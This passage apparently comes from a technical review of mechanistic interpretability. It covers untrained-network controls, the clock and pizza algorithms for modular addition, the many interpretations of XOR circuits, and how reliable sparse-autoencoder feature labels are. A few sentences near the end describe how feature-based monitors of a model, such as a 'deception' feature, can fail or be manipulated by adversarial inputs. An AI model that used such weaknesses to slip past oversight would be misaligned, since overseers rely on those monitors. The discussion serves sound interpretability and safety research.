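The perfect score for the untrained model therefore seems to depend on the particular names. In a model with random weights, "Juana" and "Kristi" have unrelated activations, so a map probably has to learn each name separately. Training gives the model some way of treating names alike, which a map can use for names that weren't used to fit it. Success on those names is much better evidence that the trained model encodes the pattern of the sentence than the original 100% was. We can't conclude much from it about whether the encoding is linear, because the non-linear map passed too.

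Testing on new inputs does not always expose a contrived map, however. In the equality task each object is a random list of numbers, so practically every object in the test is new, yet the maps for untrained networks still scored over 80%. A random layer passes on most of the information about its inputs, and a flexible map can apparently learn a rule for comparing objects from that information. Such a rule also works on new objects, so the map can generalise correctly even when the network itself does not compare them.

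Parasite features are a different problem. If one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects in every sentence and another controls the verb, a map that links the two directions should work on new sentences too. To rule out a parasite feature, the experimenter has to check whether the subject's gender affects the verb when nobody intervenes.

### The untrained network as a control

An untrained network can serve as a control in interpretability, much as a placebo does in a drug trial. The researcher keeps the architecture, the algorithm, the type of map and the examples the same, and changes only the weights. In the equality task, the large non-linear maps scored nearly 100% with trained networks and over 80% with random ones. Guessing gives about 50%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing required no training. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders also use random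 networks as controls.

The control has to test the model on cases as general as the claim covers. The trained and untrained language models both scored 100% with familiar names, which would suggest that the mapping explains the whole result, but their scores differed greatly with new names. A claim that a model represents the pattern of a sentence regardless of the names in it should therefore be checked against a control that uses new names.

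A trained network may match an algorithm better than an untrained one does and still not represent the variable in question. Training changes many things at once, and some other change may have made the map easier to learn. The small Pythia models show why ordinary performance also needs checking, since an algorithm can't explain how a model completes sentences correctly if the model doesn't do so.

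The five questions have unusually clear answers for the untrained language model. The literal property is the value of half the coordinates that the map produces, together with the effect of swapping them. The mapping pairs those values with ABAB or ABBA. Only the search determines this pairing, because the model has never been trained and its later layers have not adapted to what the earlier ones encode. Testing on new names could show the mapping to be wrong, and the mapping failed that test. A rival interpretation fits at least as well, in which the coordinates identify particular names and the map contains a rule for each name.

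Most philosophical theories of content would support this verdict. On a teleological account, the coordinates of an untrained model have no function, so they cannot represent or misrepresent the pattern of a sentence. A theory that relies only on causal role is harder to reconcile with the verdict, because under the non-linear map the coordinates have the required role for every familiar name. If a successful match were enough for representation, the Pythia model would have represented who gave the mango to whom before any training.

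## Small arithmetic and logic networks: more than one correct reading

Claims about representation should be easiest to justify in networks that do arithmetic, because we know the right answers and have exact mathematical terms for the steps that lead to them. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

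### Turning numbers into angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorised those first. It got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

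The trained network places the numbers round a circle. For a frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns the angle by w = 360k/113 degrees, and the activations contain the cosine and sine of the angle for each input. The network then combines them as the school formulas for adding angles require:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

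Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is 1 when c is the right sum and lower otherwise. A journey of 113 steps makes exactly k full turns, so the wrapping takes care of itself.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each step is 44.6 degrees, so, ignoring full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. The first formula gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees, the angle for 37.

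With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn, so 45, which is eight steps from the correct answer, 37, scores 0.998 against 1 for 37. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score only 1.4.

### Removing and keeping frequencies

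Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the logits and measuring the loss, which is close to zero when a network confidently gives the right answer. Deleting any of the five frequencies increased the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful noise.

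They also intervened earlier in the network, on the hidden neurons. The account predicts that only ten directions matter there, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Few mappings are this well supported. A formula predicts a value for every activation, so its error can be measured, whereas the claim that a neuron detects curves doesn't specify what a middling activation means. The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the readings along the ten directions. Anyone can run all 12,769 inputs, leaving no case untested. The weights from the neurons to the logits provide separate evidence, as they differ from a sum of the predicted waves by less than 0.55% of their size. The account also helped explain how the network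 learned, which it was not fitted to. When Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training using only the five frequencies, they found that it began to fall well before the network improved on unseen pairs.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the layer of ReLU neurons produces the required values. They had described only the neurons' outputs. They showed that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow simple products of waves, and that replacing those neurons with the products increased the loss by only 3%.

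The evidence also depends on how researchers order the numbers before looking for waves. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this result came from the way the networks were analysed. Every non-zero number modulo 7, for instance, is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents, so 2 × 4 is 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which is 1. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, so the original labels were the problem, as they were with black and white in Othello.

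### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second procedure. They call the first procedure, described above, the "clock". It requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention can help with. In some networks they fixed the attention weights, so that the network could only add the two inputs' positions before passing them to the neurons.

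Adding two points on a circle amounts to finding their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial with 12 at 0 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, 0.26 of the radius from the centre. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but 0.97 of the radius out, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is directly opposite, at 195 degrees. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify that line, or the pair of pizza slices around it. Doubling either 15 or 195 degrees gives 30, the position of 1. ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values, which let them roughly double an angle t because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

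The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the clock's is the second factor alone. The two procedures therefore give the same answers with different confidence. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 12 + 1, while the pizza gives it 0.26 and 0.97. The pizza fails when two numbers are exactly opposite. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. Modulo 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the networks compensate by using several circles.

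Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into tests. They measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, and divided this by how much it varies among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for their main pizza network and 0.85 for their main clock network. They also checked whether a small change to one input's position affects the output in the same way as a small change to the other's, as it should if the network only adds the positions. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network. When they kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to 33% overall and to zero at particular differences, as the formula predicts.

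Goodness of fit would have been a poor guide to which formula was right. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's isolated outputs, but the clock formula explained 75%, and a researcher who hadn't considered the pizza formula might have accepted that. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial data, where each formula explains 81% of the variance in outputs generated by the other.

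A result from one network is also weak evidence about another. Among the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had clearly circular positions. Among deeper ones, between 6% and 12% did.

### Are they the same algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza procedures belong to one family. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a number to be recovered from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer down. If the answer is 37, frequency 14 also favours 29 and 45, but other frequencies rule those two out. McCracken and colleagues found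 this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They compare it to a general search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, so in their view clock and pizza can differ in detail and still share an algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the input to the hidden neurons of a single frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas a clock should give only the rim. They also prove that the clock can't arise if every neuron adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b* and treats both inputs alike. That assumption already excludes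 the multiplication that the clock needs, so the measurements are the main evidence for their claim.

Those measurements still leave some differences between the networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to the combined angle, as the clock design requires. Neither of the tests devised by Zhong and colleagues always separates the two designs, but typical results still differ strongly on the one that measures the effect of small changes to each input. The supposed clock networks may be most fairly described as using mainly the pizza design, with some of the clock design mixed in.

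All sides agree that the input positions encode angles at a few frequencies, and that the output is highest where the angle of c matches that of a + b. They disagree about the steps in between. The claim that the network multiplies cosines may therefore be wrong, but the dispute doesn't affect the claim that the first layer represents each number as an angle.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, add that a single neuron is often the wrong unit to treat as representing the sum. In their networks, which have no attention, each neuron follows one frequency but gives a noisy signal. The neurons that share a frequency are offset evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel in something like a majority vote. They also show that a neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights. Each neuron's contribution can still be written as a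 formula, even though this kind of accident led Duede to doubt that a unit has a specifiable meaning.

### Thousands of readings of one tiny network

Researchers found the clock and pizza algorithms in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet, Maniu and Peyrard ask whether a single network has only one explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test explanations exhaustively.

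They used two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that does the task by itself and then interprets its neurons, here as logic gates. The other, "what-then-where", is the search for a given algorithm by means of swaps, as in the equality network. Each strategy raises two questions about uniqueness:

- Is there only one circuit, and does that circuit have only one interpretation?
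- Does only one algorithm match, and does it match in only one place?

Neither strategy gave a unique explanation of the XOR network. With the first, 85 circuits gave perfect answers, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. With the second, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks in that experiment had a single valid placement, and none had a single circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

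The readings conflict less than one might expect from these totals. Méloux and colleagues list the full results for another XOR network, in which four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the swap test, in 12 placements. One formula is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "it is false that both are 1 or neither is". These two use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as true. The other two formulas are related in the same way, but they add a redundant step, checking that at least one input is 1 after computing XOR. Many placements differ only because two neurons both carry "at least one", so either can fill the role. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but both can be correct, because a network can contain the same algorithm in two places.

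The circuit-first strategy gave 114,230 interpretations for the same network, and some of them conflict. One neuron has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a low one when both are 1, and something in between when they differ. A threshold of −0.003 makes it a detector of "not both", and a threshold of 0.321 makes it a detector of "neither". Each label reduces three activation levels, which track the number of inputs that are 1, to two. Swapping activations between inputs could help to choose between the labels. If later neurons respond only to "not both", replacing the activation for (0, 1) with the one for (0, 0) should leave the output unchanged. The circuit-first search checks only whether the gates fit the activations on ordinary inputs. It also accepts any circuit that works alone, even if the network contains a second mechanism that Wang and colleagues' completeness test would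 have exposed.

Stricter tests therefore reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve the rest, since rejecting a quite different explanation for having one extra node seems arbitrary. They also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

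### When two networks share an interpretation

If one network has many interpretations, it becomes unclear what it means for two networks to have the same one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence by making variants of each network, altering only parts outside its known circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. They then check how often each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The equivalence score is 0 if this is always the case and 1 if it happens only half the time.

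Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each network to follow one of six known procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, pairs within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.73, pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.92, and pairs across the two families averaged 0.13. These scores mostly agree with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families, although a few pairs across the families scored unexpectedly high.

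The method can't identify the shared interpretation, and using it requires knowing which parts of the network lie outside the circuit. But Sun and Toneva's definition clarifies the argument over clock and pizza by tying every interpretation to a chosen level of detail. The two are different at the level of scores, because no network can give the right answer to 10 + 3 a score of both 0.26 and 1, but they are the same at the level of narrowing down candidates frequency by frequency.

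### What non-uniqueness defeats

A direction can represent an angle even if other neurons hold copies of that angle, the labels could be reversed, or a coarser description is also true. Méloux and colleagues' results show, however, that a candidate shouldn't be called "the" circuit or "the" algorithm when the only evidence is that it passed the tests.

Rival readings also weaken the evidence for the candidate itself. If thousands of conflicting readings pass a test, passing it is weak evidence for any of them, and with unrestricted maps every algorithm would pass. The strength of the evidence depends on how many serious rivals failed. In the network with the full list, 52 of the 56 formulas failed the swap test, so passing it was some evidence for the other four. The circuit-first search provides no comparable evidence.

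Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what we want to predict. Knowing that the network adds angles is enough to predict its answers when it is intact. To predict which sums will fail when part of it is damaged, we also need to know whether it uses the pizza algorithm, because if it does, sums of numbers at nearly opposite angles will fail first.

### The five questions for a sum and a gate

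| Question | Two directions for frequency 14 in the addition network | The three-level neuron in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the literal property? | The readings along both directions, and the rise in loss when someone removes them | Its activation for each pair of inputs |
| What is the mapping? | The readings are multiples of the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b | Activations above a cut mean 1, those below it mean 0 |
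| What fixes it? | Training, the weights that lead to the logits, and people's labels for the tokens | Training, and the researcher's choice of cut |
| What would have shown it wrong? | A poor fit to the waves, or no harm from removing the frequency | A changed output after a swap between inputs that the gate treats alike |
| Which rival fits as well? | The same angle with every number relabelled | The other cut, or a count of the inputs that are 1 |

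The addition network also has a rival reading. Suppose we double every label modulo 113, so that the token for 50 now stands for 100 and the token for 100 stands for 87. The sum 100 + 50 = 37 becomes 87 + 100 = 74, which is also correct, and so is every other relabelled sum. Frequency 14 becomes frequency 7. As with the faces and arrows in the equality task, no experiment inside the network can distinguish the two labellings.

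## Labelled features in language models: from an activation pattern to a named concept

Researchers who study modular addition know which quantities to look for, but nobody has a list of everything to look for in a language model, which deals with subjects as varied as bridges, tax law and French verbs. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations into thousands or millions of features. Another language model then usually names each feature from examples of text that activate it.

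### From activations to features

Let x be the list of activations at one position in a text. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, gives every feature a strength:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc holds the encoder's weights and b_enc holds a constant for each feature. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from these strengths:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small on average:

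‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. Some versions instead keep only the k largest strengths (TopK) or learn a threshold that a strength has to pass (JumpReLU). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations. In their main comparison, about 160 features were active at a time.

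Suppose an autoencoder is applied to the earlier layer with two neurons and three properties, and both its halves use the three directions 120 degrees apart, with all constants set to zero. If only the first property is present, at strength 1, the encoder gives strengths of 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two properties are both present at strength 1, the encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activations at half their size, with an error of 0.25. Like superposition, this autoencoder works best when properties rarely occur together.

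### From features to words

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure to label features. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of what those passages had in common. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 other passages. Half of these activated the feature at various strengths, and the other half were random passages that did not. The second copy had to identify which passages activated the feature using only the description. The label's score was the accuracy of these answers, with 50% expected from guessing.

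A statement such as "this feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge" therefore depends on two mappings, either of which can be wrong even if the other is right. The autoencoder maps activations to features, and the label maps a feature to words.

The autoencoder can learn features that differ from the model's own, because its training rewards sparse reconstructions regardless of what the model does with the activations. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a model with a direction for each of three colours and three shapes. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With six features, a red circle needs a strength of 1 for "red" and 1 for "circle", and the penalty is 2λ. A single "red circle" feature, pointing halfway between the two, reconstructs the same activations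 with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. An autoencoder with room for all nine combinations will therefore tend to learn those instead of the model's six directions.

A label can be too broad and still score well, because random passages are easy to rule out. Suppose a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge but its label is "bridges". If one of the 50 random passages mentions some other bridge, the label still scores 99%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between narrow and broad tests in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Their rule for which tokens activate a feature associated with the letter *b* scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

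### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known labelled feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. According to Anthropic, the feature was active for English mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and pictures of it. This range rules out the simple alternative that the feature stands for the English words "Golden Gate".

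Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the researchers turned the feature up, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge. The effect was easy to see and was related to the feature's label.

A feature's label fits its strongest activations best. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The curve detector in InceptionV1 had the same problem, since many images that activated it weakly contained no visible curve. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to count a feature as active only above about half its maximum. That would make the label more accurate, but it would leave the weaker values uninterpreted, and later layers receive those values too. If a later part of the model adds up several features, someone who can interpret only their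 high values doesn't understand the sum.

Steering, which means turning a feature up or down, cannot settle what the feature represents. Turning up a feature for San Francisco's landmarks might also make Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplification can also push a feature far beyond any value it has on ordinary text. In addition, the autoencoder's encoder weights determine which texts activate a feature, while steering adds the feature's decoder direction. These are different lists of numbers, so the effects of steering are only indirect evidence about what activates the feature. A more specific test would be to turn the feature down on texts about the bridge and check whether the model becomes worse at following references to the bridge but not to Alcatraz.

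### What researchers use features for

Research on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026 has gone well beyond demonstrations of this kind. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites work that uses the autoencoders to debug AI models in everyday use, and a study that looked for possible signs of disease inside a model of epigenetics, the chemical marks that regulate genes. Korznikov and colleagues mention uses in research on how models reason and on why narrow extra training can make a model misbehave much more broadly.

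In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks and announced that it was giving the method lower priority. On a benchmark from the same year, simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

A wrong label does less harm in some of these uses than in others. If biologists use a feature to identify a possible sign of disease, they can test it on patients' samples, and a wrong label wastes some of their time. Someone who relies on a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model may have no such test.

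### Random features as a control

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores could distinguish learned features from largely random ones by comparing ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first kept every decoder direction at its random starting value. The second let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or higher. The third kept the encoder's weights random, so which texts activated each feature was largely a matter of chance. The remaining parts of each version were trained as usual on 500 million tokens.

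Besides labels, they used three measures. The first was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. The second was how well the single best feature could detect a concept such as the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.50. The third was causal editing. For example, they replaced some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying its people speak French. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

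| Version | Explained variance | Best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with nearly random directions also had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the measures can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They say they are criticizing the measures rather than autoencoders in general.

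Their summary that the random versions "match" the trained ones is too strong. The fully trained autoencoders reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of the larger Llama 3 8B. They also detected concepts significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons and performed significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30.

The "nearly random" directions can also align with real features much more closely than random directions do. If r is a random direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A good score for this version therefore doesn't show that random directions are enough.

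The version with the random encoder is the relevant control for labels, because a label describes which texts activate a feature, and the other two versions could learn this freely. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. That is far worse than the trained average, but it is still a warning that a feature can get a decent label even when training has had little effect on its activation pattern. This is probably because the language model gives similar activations to texts with similar meanings, so the texts with the highest activations along almost any direction have something in common.

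The results for causal editing are the hardest to interpret. The score averages how often the edited fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. On one layer of Llama, a failed autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 and its fully trained counterpart scored only 0.527, so the test barely distinguished them.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. So good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found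 the true features, even when true features exist.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) changed the language model instead, training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The automatic label scores did not distinguish these models from trained ones. Like the untrained networks that matched an algorithm, a random model still passes on information about its input. A feature that responds to one particular word can therefore have a label that correctly describes what activates it, even though the model has not learned to use that feature.

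### Concepts that curve

The activations for some concepts may form a shape that a single feature cannot capture. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues examined concepts with a natural order, such as years, ages, colours and temperatures, in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay on a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold. Days of the week formed a ring, as earlier studies had found. When the researchers moved the activations gradually along the ring from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape affects how the model answers.

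An autoencoder can encode a curve in several ways. In the ideal case, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of features covers the whole space that the curve lies in. In shattering, separate features respond to separate stretches of the curve. In dilution, many overlapping and partly redundant features encode the curve together. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder, all with an explained variance above 0.85, and mostly found dilution. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be accurate for one of these features, even though no single feature represents the year.

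This helps to explain why steering often disappoints. In a simple example, the days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Wednesday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 51.4 degrees. Adding Thursday's direction, at strength 1, to the activations for Wednesday gives a point at 25.7 degrees and 1.80 from the centre. That point is halfway between the two days in angle, but far outside the circle. Reaching Thursday would also require subtracting Wednesday's direction.

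There are many equally good ways to divide a curve into features, which may also explain why autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose found in 2025. Bhalla and colleagues take this as a partial defence of autoencoders, since the group of features preserves the curve's shape even if no single feature does. They recover such groups by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method also revealed a structure nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But accepting this defence means giving up the idea that each feature has its own concept.

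### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, separate two questions that a label runs together: which texts activate a feature, and what changes in the output when someone removes it. Removing feature j, with strength z_j and direction d_j, changes the rebuilt activations by

−z_j d_j

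Removing a feature always changes the model's activations in the same direction, but the later layers process this change differently in each text. Hoang and colleagues removed features of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the logits.

Some of the features helped the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 shifted the logits in one consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had effects confined, or nearly confined, to a few dimensions. Other features were active in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as repeating whatever word followed an earlier phrase. Of the 239 features selected for such tasks, only three shifted the logits in one consistent direction.

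Removing nine of these features together still reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% in a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words. Removing nine others that were about as active left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues compare features of this kind to pointers in a computer program, which store the location of a value. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another performs the same function in both while affecting different words.

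Inconsistent effects don't refute a label, since a feature for France could reasonably favour "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in another. But they do mean that an engineer can't predict from the label what turning the feature up will do. Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Arad and others, which found that some features mainly track patterns in the input while others have an understandable effect on the output. Researchers who choose features by what activates them can easily miss the second kind.

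Labels also imply that a feature's activation should stay much the same when a text changes slightly but keeps its subject. Hoang and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which tiny adversarial changes to the input could manipulate the concepts that features seemed to represent. Such changes may be rare in ordinary texts, but anyone who uses features to monitor a model for deliberate misuse has to expect them.

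### A criterion for the right features

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) defend features in general terms. They define the basic units of a network's activations, which they call atoms, by two criteria. Fidelity is how well the atoms rebuild the activations, measured by explained variance. Stability is how well one can tell the atoms and their combinations apart.

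Stability is based on a theorem from signal processing. Let K be the largest number of atoms in any activation and μ the largest overlap between two atoms, where perpendicular directions have an overlap of 0 and identical ones an overlap of 1. If

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no activation can be built from K or fewer atoms in two different ways. The three directions 120 degrees apart show what happens otherwise. Their overlap is 0.5, but for K = 2 the theorem requires less than 0.33. The first two directions add up to exactly the negative of the third. So the same activations could mean that the first two properties are present or that the third is present at strength −1. The stability score is roughly the share of atoms and activations, leaving out the most extreme, for which the condition holds.

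Hu and colleagues also prove that if activations are sums of nearly perpendicular atoms, with strengths well above the interference between them, then an autoencoder with suitable thresholds can rebuild the activations exactly from those atoms. Their version, which allows strongly negative strengths as well as positive ones, had a stability above 98 out of 100 and a fidelity between 85.5 and 97.3 across all eight combinations of data and model, including two image generators. A TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had a stability of only 39.

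The proof assumes that there are atoms to find. It shows that a suitable autoencoder exists, but training might not find it. The right features can also fail the stability criterion. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, about 20 features were active at a time, so the theorem would require an overlap below 0.026. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, yet TopK recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common.

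Wrong features may also pass the test. The theorem holds for directions of length 1, but Hu and colleagues' overlap formula shortens the directions when there are more atoms than dimensions. For two identical atoms in a one-dimensional space, the formula gives an overlap of 0.5, which passes the test for K = 1 even though nothing distinguishes the atoms. Researchers would need to rescale the directions to length 1 before relying on the score.

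Hu and colleagues regard a unique decomposition as necessary but not sufficient for a single meaning. Across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, stability correlated at 0.71 with the consistency of the features' meanings. They also compared their atoms with HowNet, a dictionary in which experts describe words by basic units of meaning. A single atom was enough for only about 1% of these units, and most required more than six atoms from various layers. Even a feature that meets the criteria therefore usually corresponds to a fragment of a human concept.

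### Concepts as sets of examples

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues treated a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. On this view, a label is correct if the two sets match, which researchers can measure. A feature detects a concept if it is active for every example of the concept, and separates it if it is also inactive for everything else in the data. A stricter standard, approximation, also requires a close match on possible inputs outside the data.

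One feature may not be enough to pick out a cluster of examples, because a feature in a basic autoencoder is active on only one side of a flat boundary. It can separate a cluster at the edge of the data, but not one surrounded by others. Several features together can isolate a surrounded cluster if each excludes some of its neighbours. In one artificial case, the match rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. Labelled separately, each of the seven would look like a jumble of concepts.

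The feature that best fits a concept may itself be better described by a different concept. For example, a feature may be active for every tiger and also for every car. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using tokens that begin with a given letter. For each letter, they considered the features that were active on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. The feature's tokens approximately matched the letter's tokens in only 5% of cases. The feature for *b* was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to track something like a *b* near the start.

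On this account, a feature with no simple label still represents a concept, namely its set of inputs, for which people happen to have no word. But this brings back the disjunction problem. If a feature responds to both tigers and cars, "tiger or car" fits it perfectly, so its response to a car is not a mistake. Calling that response a mistake requires a reason to choose "tiger" that can't be found in the sets. Sets also can't separate concepts that apply to exactly the same things, such as "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" if every animal with one also has the other.

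### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong one. Researchers often combine the strong version with the assumption that each direction has one meaning people can understand. The result is the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a long enough list of labelled features would completely describe a model. It would also support an appealing safety plan, in which researchers list every feature and check that none is dangerous.

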